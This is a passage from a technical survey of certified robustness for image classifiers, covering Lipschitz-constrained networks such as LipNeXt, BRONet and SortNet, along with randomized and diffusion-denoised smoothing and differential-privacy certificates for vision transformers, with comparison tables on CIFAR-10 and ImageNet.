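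Most of the gap between the certified and empirical records comes from differences in the networks and training that each can use. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top leaderboard entry, a WRN-94-16, has a robust accuracy 38 points above MTL-IBP's certified accuracy. EDAC, using the same CNN7 as MTL-IBP, is about 7 points above MTL-IBP. The WRN-94-16 is another 31 points higher, but it has more than 20 times as many parameters as the CNN7 and was also trained on synthetic data.

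## Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change for a given change in its input. If the constant is known and small, a single forward pass can certify a prediction, whereas the verifiers used on interval-trained networks may need up to 1,000 seconds per image. But every layer must meet a strict limit, which ordinary convolutions, skip connections and attention all violate. Most research on these networks concerns ℓ2 perturbations, because ℓ∞ robustness needs a different kind of unit.

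### From a gap between scores to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. For ℓ2 robustness both norms are Euclidean, and the constant of a linear layer is then the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Constants multiply across layers. If one layer stretches distances by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the pair stretches them by at most 6. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the general rule, Lip(g ∘ f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f).

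A certificate follows from the gap between the top two scores. Let y be the top class and k any other. The gap f_y − f_k is the inner product of the output with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, and this vector has length √2. A perturbation δ moves the output by at most L · ‖δ‖, so it changes the gap by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. The answer therefore cannot change while

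‖δ‖ < (f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x)) / (√2 · L)

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network scores an image's top class 0.3 above the runner-up. The certified radius is then 0.3/√2 = 0.212. Papers usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. The prediction for this image is certified at 36/255 but not at 72/255, which requires a lead of about 0.4. All three radii are below the perturbation limit of 0.5 used by the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 leaderboard.

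### Why orthogonal layers keep the bound tight

The product of the layers' constants is always an upper bound on the network's constant, but for an ordinary network it is usually far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product grows to about a million while the true constant is still 1.

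Dividing each layer by its own constant lowers the bound to 1, but in the example each pair would then shrink every input by a factor of 4. After ten pairs, almost no gap would remain between the scores, so the certified radius would be valid but tiny.

Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems. If WᵀW = I, the layer preserves the length of every input (‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖). A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is exact at any depth.

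Other parts of the network also have to change. ReLU has a constant of 1 but shortens the feature vector whenever it sets a negative value to zero, so most of these networks use MaxMin, which sorts features in pairs and preserves the vector's length. Batch normalisation breaks the bound by rescaling features. An ordinary skip connection, x + F(x), can have a constant of 2 even when F has a constant of 1. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library for these networks, offers substitutes that include centring features without rescaling them and taking a weighted average of x and F(x).

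These restrictions do not necessarily limit what a network can represent. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Lipschitz-bounded networks, describes proofs that certain 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. One proof covers residual networks with ReLU. The question is open for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier's scores.

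### How the main designs build their layers

Making a dense layer orthogonal is fairly easy. Convolutions are harder because their windows overlap, so orthogonalising each kernel separately does not make the whole operation orthogonal. Several designs use a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. The main designs differ in how they constrain the weights:

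- Cayley layers, from *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021), compute W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ at each frequency. The result is orthogonal whenever A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A.
- SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) uses the exponential I + A + A²/2! + …, which is also orthogonal for a skew-symmetric A. It works directly on the image but cuts off the series, after 5 terms in training and 12 in use, so it is only approximately orthogonal. Each term also costs another convolution.
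- AOL, from Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, starts from an unrestricted matrix P and divides column i by the square root of Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ. The constant is then at most 1, and training tends to bring the matrix close to orthogonal.
- SLL builds a skip connection and an activation σ into one layer, x − 2W D⁻¹ σ(Wᵀx + b), where D is a diagonal matrix of sums like those in AOL. The subtracted term can shrink or reverse part of a change in the input but never lengthen it.
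- LiResNet, from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), uses residual blocks that are linear, x + Wx, with the activation outside. The constant of such a block is that of the single matrix I + W, so the bound, unlike an interval bound, doesn't treat the two branches separately. LiResNet does not force its blocks to be orthogonal. It estimates their constants during training and penalises the product.
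- BRONet uses W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses any vector in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors alone. This is exactly orthogonal without a series or an iteration. V can have fewer columns than rows, which saves memory.

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) later added eight dense layers to LiResNet and synthetic images to its training data. Large dense layers tend to overfit in ordinary training, but here the Lipschitz limit kept them smooth, and orthogonal dense layers worked best.

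The training loss also matters, because the certificate depends on the gap and ordinary cross-entropy does little to enlarge it once the network classifies an image correctly. Many losses therefore subtract an offset from the correct class's score during training, which forces the network to learn a larger gap. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, which introduced BRONet, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) also reduce the loss on images that already have a large gap, arguing that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity and can't give every image a large one.

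In BRONet's ImageNet experiments, the starting LiResNet had 35.3% certified accuracy at 36/255. The new loss added 1.3 points, a different way of reducing resolution added 0.5, and the BRO layer added another 0.5. More than half of BRONet's improvement therefore came from the loss rather than the architecture.

### Comparing layers at equal cost

Papers on new layers often use different network sizes and training times. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven types of layer in the same plain convolutional network, with the same loss and 24 hours of training on one A100 GPU. They trained up to four network sizes for each type, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each size on validation images.

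The comparison includes three more layers. BCOP builds a kernel from several small orthogonal matrices, LOT orthogonalises with a matrix square root, and CPL resembles SLL but has one scaling factor for the whole layer. The table gives each layer's best certified accuracy at 36/255 among the sizes tested.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
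| CPL | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | – |
| SLL | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

The choice of layer changes results by about five points on CIFAR-10. Prach and colleagues attribute the differences to skip connections, which SOC, CPL and SLL contain in some form. Next they place AOL and LOT, which start out as the identity, followed by BCOP and Cayley. The explanation fits SOC and CPL well, but SLL ties for last on CIFAR-100 and beats only BCOP on TinyImageNet.

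The layers also differ in training time and memory use. SOC takes about three times as long to train as an ordinary convolution, and the largest LOT network did not fit in 80 GB of memory. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because it performs nearly as well as SOC with less computation.

The differences between layer types shrink with better training, as do the gains from redesigned blocks in adversarial training. Lai and colleagues tested seven layer types in the LiResNet architecture, training each version with 4 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% (LOT) to 78.3% (BRO). SOC reached 78.2% and LiResNet's own regularised layers 78.1%, so the top three are within 20 test images of one another. The Cayley version reached 77.7% even though memory limits restricted it to 6 convolutional layers instead of 12.

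### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed LipNeXt, a 1-Lipschitz network without convolution or attention, to scale to billions of parameters. They identified the computation required by orthogonal layers as the main obstacle. Cayley, SOC and BRO layers all convert free parameters into an orthogonal matrix at every training step. LipNeXt instead stores orthogonal matrices and updates them in a way that keeps them orthogonal.

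An ordinary gradient step, which adds a small matrix to X, would make X slightly non-orthogonal. LipNeXt multiplies instead:

X ← X · exp(Δ)

Here Δ is a skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. Its exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product. The update therefore moves along the curved surface, or manifold, that the orthogonal matrices form.

Computing an exact matrix exponential at every step would be slow, but the steps are small, so LipNeXt can truncate the series. If the size of Δ is below 0.05, it uses only I + Δ + Δ²/2, and the first omitted term, Δ³/6, is at most about 0.00002 in size. It uses one or two more terms for larger steps, and the full exponential for steps of size 1 or more. SOC also truncates the series, but it needs more terms because it exponentiates its whole parameter matrix, which is not small.

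Small errors still accumulate, so LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch. To steady the training, it also periodically undoes half of the total movement over the last several steps. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% without the end-of-epoch correction, and to 72.4% without the partial reversal.

#### Shifts in place of convolution

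Orthogonal matrices mix the channels at one position, but a network also has to combine information from different positions. LipNeXt does this by moving some channels sideways. In each block, an orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels, a shift S moves a sixteenth of them by one position in each of four directions, and Rᵀ reverses the mixing. A second orthogonal matrix M and an activation follow:

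Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b)

The term p is a learned code for position. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. The shift moves values that leave one edge of the image to the opposite edge, so it only rearranges them and preserves the vector's length exactly.

A theorem in the paper explains why Hu and colleagues chose shifts. A single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts its input and possibly changes its sign.

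The "only if" part of the published proof has a gap, and the statement fails for very small images. For example, the 2-by-2 kernel with entries ½, ½, ½ and −½ preserves distances on a 2-by-2 image, although none of its entries is zero. The theorem holds when the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high for a k-by-k kernel, which covers normal use. A kernel that preserves distances must have a zero inner product with every shifted copy of itself. If a kernel has two or more nonzero entries, we can shift the copy so that its first nonzero entry, reading row by row, lies on the original's last nonzero entry. No other nonzero entries overlap, so the inner product is the product of these two entries, which is not zero.

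The theorem covers only kernels that act on one channel, so it doesn't show that convolutions in general are unsuitable. Cayley and BRO layers mix channels and can be orthogonal with larger kernels. The advantage of shifts is that they have no parameters and take almost no computation.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 support these design choices. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that shifting every channel removes information about where features came from. Filling the edges with zeros instead of wrapping around lowered accuracy only slightly, to 72.6%.

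### Certified accuracy and synthetic data

The CIFAR-10 results below come from Hu et al. and Lai et al. The last four networks trained on both original and synthetic images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27M | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
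| SLL | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LiResNet, synthetic data | 83M | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| BRONet, synthetic data | 68M | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, synthetic data | 256M | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
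| LipNeXt, synthetic data | 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without synthetic data, the small LipNeXt has 1.4 to 3.0 points higher certified accuracy than LiResNet at every radius, with fewer parameters. The ranking of methods depends on the radius. AOL is near the bottom at 36/255 but first at 108/255, partly because its training loss favors large margins over clean accuracy.

Synthetic training data raises certified accuracy more than any of the recent architectures does. In the three networks tested both with and without it, the gain is 6.0 to 8.3 points at 36/255 and 10.2 to 12.0 points at 108/255. Synthetic data also allows networks to grow without losing certified accuracy. On the original images alone, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. With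 synthetic images added, doubling the size from 256 to 512 million parameters improved every score.

The certified accuracy of these networks is still far below the best accuracy under attack. The best network here certifies 55.8% of images at a radius of 0.424, while the leading WRN-70-16 has 84.97% accuracy under attack at the larger radius of 0.5.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a radius of 36/255 and for a radius of 1, which is more common in work on randomized smoothing.

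| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | none | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86M | none | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | 2M | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | none | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | none | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

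LipNeXt's advantage is clearest at radius 1, where the larger version's certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's, but it also has about 40 times as many parameters. At radius 36/255, an 86-million-parameter BRONet trained with synthetic data beats the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt and trails the 2-billion-parameter version by half a point. Hu and colleagues did not train LipNeXt on synthetic ImageNet images, so the table doesn't show how much those would improve it.

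The 1-billion-parameter version of LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per training epoch on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 for the much smaller BRONet. LipNeXt also trains reliably with 16-bit numbers, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

### Depth against width at one billion parameters

Each LipNeXt block has two square matrices, so the parameter count grows linearly with depth and with the square of the width. Hu and colleagues varied depth and width while keeping the total at about one billion parameters. They trained on 400 of ImageNet's classes and certified at radius 1.

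| Depth | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1% | 28.9% |

The best shape, at 32 layers, is only 1.4 points better than the worst. This optimum is also uncertain, because the network with depth 128 and width 2,048 has 28.9% certified accuracy in the table but 26.8% in a second experiment that varies only depth. That 2.1-point difference is larger than the whole range in the table.

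Widening the network still helped more than deepening it. A network with depth 32 and width 2,048 had 26.2% certified accuracy. Doubling its width, which quadrupled the parameters, added 3.8 points, while quadrupling its depth added 0.6 or 2.7 points, depending on which of the two results is right. Interval-bound training also benefits more from width than from depth.

### When a certificate is wrong

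A Lipschitz certificate's reliability depends on the code correctly limiting the constant. Boissin and colleagues tested published layers numerically and found that one activation, HouseHolder, lacked a factor of 1/√2, which made its constant √2 instead of 1. With one such activation, the true radius might be about 25/255 when the reported radius is 36/255, and each additional one could reduce it further.

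Estimating constants carries a similar risk. LiResNet uses the power method, which estimates the most a matrix can stretch a vector by approaching the true value from below. Stopping early therefore gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal analysis of the code for GloRo, which LiResNet's training builds on. The analysis found flaws that let a demonstration certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. Brau and colleagues also caution that LipNeXt's certificates depend on the low-precision arithmetic used in training.

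The theorem guarantees robustness for exact numbers, so a deployed network also needs a check of its actual weights. None of this suggests that the rankings above are wrong.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz bound

Dot-product attention compares patches by multiplying their features together, then uses the results to weight those same features. For example, suppose an image has two patches, each described by a single number, a and b, and all the layer's weights are 1. The output for the first patch is then an average of a and b, weighted by a softmax over the scores a · a and a · b.

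At a = 0 both scores are 0, so the output is b/2. If a now changes slightly, the output changes at a rate of

1/2 + b²/4

The rate is 25.5 with b = 10 and about 2,500 with b = 100. Since b can be any number, no constant limits the rate for all inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so a finite constant exists for real images, but it grows with the square of the features' size and gives very small certificates.

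Researchers have tried several ways to bound attention's Lipschitz constant. One replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance between patches, which gives attention a Lipschitz constant, but the bound worsens as the number of patches grows. LipsFormer changes the whole transformer. According to Brau and colleagues, it compares patches by scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between features, and limits the weights of its skip connections. It also replaces layer normalisation, which can amplify changes without limit when a patch's features are nearly equal. LipsFormer has mainly been used to stabilise training, not to certify robustness.

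Another approach keeps ordinary attention and bounds its sensitivity near a given input. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove a bound that depends on how each patch distributes its attention. One factor in the bound is at most 1/2. It approaches 0 when a patch attends almost entirely to one other patch, and is also small when the patch spreads its attention evenly over many. Training with a penalty on this factor improved robustness under attack on CIFAR and Imagenette. However, the bound describes sensitivity only at a single input, and a certificate requires a bound that holds throughout the ball around that input.

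LipShiFT is a Lipschitz version of ShiftViT, which keeps a transformer's layout but replaces attention with shifts that exchange information between patches, much as LipNeXt does. Yudin and colleagues group it with designs that abandon attention, so its certificates are not evidence that attention can be certified.

Brau and colleagues conclude that, to their knowledge, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. Better recipes and synthetic data closed the gap for ViTs in adversarial training, but the obstacle here is a missing Lipschitz bound. More data can't provide that bound, although it may increase the differences between class scores.

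### ℓ∞ certificates and SortNet

An ℓ2 certificate guarantees little protection against ℓ∞ attacks. On a CIFAR image, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can have an ℓ2 norm of up to about 55ε. A certified ℓ2 radius of 36/255 therefore guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 0.65/255, far below the usual 8/255.

The alternative is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm. The certified radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by 2L, where L is this constant, because a perturbation can lower the top score and raise the second by the same amount. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit of a linear layer add up to at most 1, the layer's constant in this norm is at most 1. Each unit is then little more than a weighted average, which severely limits what the network can do.

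Majority vote is a precise example of this limit. Each input has an odd number d of coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1, and its class is the sign that occurs more often. Two inputs from different classes differ by 2 in at least one coordinate, so a classifier could in principle have a radius of 1 everywhere. The average of the coordinates obeys the weight limit, but when one sign occurs only once more than the other, the average is ±1/d and certifies a radius of only 1/d.

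Extra layers barely help if the activation acts on each unit separately and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, as ReLU does. If we flip each of the d inputs on its own and add up the sizes of the changes in a given unit, the total for an input unit is 2. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1, so its total is also at most 2, and the same holds at every depth. When the majority wins by one vote, flipping any of its (d + 1)/2 inputs must change the answer. If the network certifies a radius r, each of those flips must move its output by at least 2r, so r is at most 2/(d + 1). With 101 inputs, this limit is about 0.02, while the largest possible radius for the task is 1.

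Sorting the inputs and taking the median avoids this limit. In this example, the median is always 1 or −1, and it never changes by more than the largest change in any input, so it certifies the full radius of 1. GroupSort activations, which generalize MaxMin, sort features within small groups. There is a proof that such networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but Brau and colleagues note that it applies to the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to ℓ2.

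ℓ∞-distance networks replace the weighted sum with a distance. Each unit computes

u(x) = max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

By the triangle inequality, u changes by no more than the largest change in any input, whatever the weights are, so layers of these units have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They are hard to train because the maximum usually depends on only one input, which leaves most weights with no gradient.

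SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, generalises the ℓ∞-distance unit. Each SortNet unit sorts the values |xᵢ + bᵢ| and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list, using weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives an ℓ∞-distance unit, and putting it on the middle value gives a median.

This design lets SortNet reach 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about five points more than interval-trained CNN7s, but SortNet trails the best of them at 2/255.

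## Randomized smoothing, which works with any architecture

Randomized smoothing works with any network, including a transformer, because it needs only the network's predictions, whereas interval bounds and Lipschitz constants require layers that are easy to analyse. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common prediction, and uses the size of the majority to certify an ℓ2 radius. At radius 1, it certifies far more ImageNet images than deterministic methods do.

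### From a majority to a radius

Let f be any classifier, known as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise z, with standard deviation σ, is present in every value of the image:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + z) = c )

Suppose the top class has probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then gives the same answer for every perturbation shorter than

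R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If p is only 0.6, the radius is 0.13.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would suffer most from a perturbation δ, which shifts the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. Among all classifiers that give the top class with probability p around x, the worst is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its probability of giving the top class after the shift is

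Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier does at least as well, so the radius is valid for all of them. It is also the largest radius that p alone can guarantee.

### Failure probability and cost

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. To reach a lower bound of 0.99, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must receive the guessed class.

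The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about 3.2σ. Certifying a large radius therefore requires a large σ, but heavier noise hides more of the image. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

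Certifying one image took them 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026), which aims to predict the radius with fewer forward passes, puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

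### How two ResNets became the baselines

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the certificate is equally valid for a convolutional network and a transformer. Architecture affects accuracy through p, since a network that classifies more of the noisy copies correctly gets a larger radius. Ordinary networks classify very few of them correctly. At σ = 0.25, Shao and colleagues measured about 5% accuracy for a ViT-S/16 and 6% for two ResNets.

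Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images, using ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Later papers on smoothing kept both networks. ResNet-110 is deep but small. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), which smooths ensembles of these networks, gives its size as 1.7 million parameters, about a twentieth of a WRN-28-10. A small network is convenient when each certificate takes 100,000 forward passes, but researchers kept using it so that their results would be comparable. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al., 2025) still used ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 for a fair comparison with earlier methods.

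With ResNet-50 as the base classifier, ensembling and better training raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 from 37% in 2019 to 44.6% with the 2021 ensembles.

### A diffusion denoiser and a pre-trained transformer

Denoised smoothing, a method from 2020, removes the noise before classification, so it can use a classifier that was never trained on noisy images. The certificate needs no new proof because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier f.

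Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a public diffusion model as the denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. Diffusion models learn to remove noise at many strengths, each with its own timestep t and scaling factor αₜ. Carlini and colleagues chose the timestep at which (1 − αₜ)/αₜ equals σ², multiplied the noisy image by √αₜ, and ran the denoiser once. On ImageNet, they combined a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a BEiT-L classifier with 305 million, without retraining either. BEiT-L is a transformer pre-trained on extra data, and its clean accuracy was 88.6%.

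| ImageNet radius | Best earlier smoothing result | Diffusion denoiser and BEiT-L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The gain is large at small radii but disappears at 1.5. Carlini and colleagues suggest that under heavy noise the denoiser fills in details that belong to a different class.

### How much comes from each part

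On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues tested two classifiers behind the same denoiser. One was a WRN-28-10 trained only on CIFAR-10. The other was a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, with more than twice as many parameters. They also fine-tuned each classifier on denoised CIFAR-10 images.

| Classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
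| ViT-B/16 | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| WRN-28-10, fine-tuned | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

Without fine-tuning, the ViT leads by 5 to 7 points at every radius. After fine-tuning, it leads by 2.6 points at radius 0.25 and trails by 0.9 at radius 1. Most of its advantage therefore came from tolerating the denoiser's errors better, which the WideResNet could learn to do from CIFAR-10 alone. The small remaining lead could come from attention, size or pre-training, since the models differ in all three.

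The denoiser has a larger effect. Carlini and colleagues trained one diffusion model only on noise with σ = 0.5 and another on the full range of noise. At σ = 0.5, the same ViT correctly classified 60.1% of images denoised by the first model and 72.3% of those denoised by the second.

A better denoising procedure also nearly removed the gap between the classifiers. At σ = 1, the WideResNet classified 35.8% of denoised images correctly and the ViT 50.8%. With a sampler that runs the diffusion model 35 times per image, the scores rose to 53.8% and 54.0%. These accuracies are not certified, because running the model 35 times on each of 100,000 copies would be very slow. Even with a single run per copy, the CIFAR-10 pipeline takes about two minutes to certify an image on an A100 GPU, at 825 copies per second.

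Carlini and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons on ImageNet, so nobody can tell how much the denoiser, the transformer and its pre-training data each contributed to the 54.3% there.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia and colleagues kept the ImageNet denoiser but used a smaller transformer, BEiT-v2 base, with 87 million parameters. Without fine-tuning, it had 54% certified accuracy at radius 1, the same as BEiT-L. Fine-tuning on denoised images raised this to 59%. They then searched for noise that the denoiser handles badly and trained on the resulting images. This raised accuracy to 64%, apparently the highest figure published for this radius. The ten-point gain required no change in architecture, but they tested on only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of about five points.

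Hedayatnia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are also evidence that a transformer is unnecessary at larger radii. Their ResNet-110 with the same training reached 46.6% at radius 1, compared with 35.5% for Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT. At radius 0.25, it was about ten points behind the ViT. The two papers used different test samples, but the 11-point lead at radius 1 is much larger than the sampling error on Hedayatnia and colleagues' 500 images.

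Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image instead of using one σ for all images. They prove that the certificate remains valid if the chosen σ is constant throughout the certified ball. The failure probabilities of the two networks add up, and certification takes about 60% longer. On ImageNet, their method certified 48.0% at radius 1, against 41.0% for the best earlier method of this type. In their tests, Carlini and colleagues' method with a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 52.4% at radius 1 but nothing at radius 2, where the adaptive method certified 17.0%. A fixed σ is therefore still better for a single target radius, but adapting σ lets one classifier cover a wider range of radii.

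*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times faster than ordinary smoothing. The method passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network around each image. Its certificates therefore seem to depend on how well that approximation fits the network, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any function.

### Probabilistic and deterministic guarantees at radius 1

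| ImageNet classifier | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | deterministic | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-50 (Cohen and colleagues) | 99.9% confidence | 57% | 37% |
| BEiT-L with denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 99.9% confidence | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| BEiT-v2 base with denoiser (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 99.9% confidence | 79% | 64% |

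Even the 2019 ResNet-50 has certified accuracy 15 points higher than the best deterministic network, LipNeXt from Hu and colleagues, which has about 80 times as many parameters. Smoothing also does better on CIFAR-10, where the fine-tuned WRN-28-10 reaches 63.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt with synthetic data reaches 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.424.

A Lipschitz certificate, however, is certain if the arithmetic is correct, and it takes one forward pass. A smoothing certificate takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes and has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. It also applies to the ideal smoothed classifier g, which a deployed system can only approximate by sampling. An attacker who makes the vote close can force such a system to abstain, even within the certified radius.

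As on CIFAR-10, neither type of ℓ2 certificate guarantees much against ℓ∞ attacks. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 0.66/255, far below the 4/255 used on the leaderboard.

### Differential-privacy certificates for vision transformers

Noise can also enter inside the network. PixelDP, which preceded Cohen and colleagues' work, adds it after an early layer and borrows its certificate from differential privacy. A random function M is differentially private in this sense if, for any two images x and x′ within distance L and any set T of outputs,

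P( M(x) ∈ T ) ≤ e^a · P( M(x′) ∈ T ) + b

for small constants a and b. No perturbation of size L can then change the average class scores by much, so a large enough lead for the top class certifies the prediction. Later layers can't weaken the guarantee, because they see only the noisy features. The layers before the noise do need a known limit on how much they amplify changes.

In September 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues applied this method to ViTs in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*. Because attention has no global Lipschitz bound, they added the noise right after the linear layer that turns patches into vectors. When they moved the noise behind the first attention block, the network learned to ignore it. Accuracy stayed at its noise-free level, but the network had no valid certificate.

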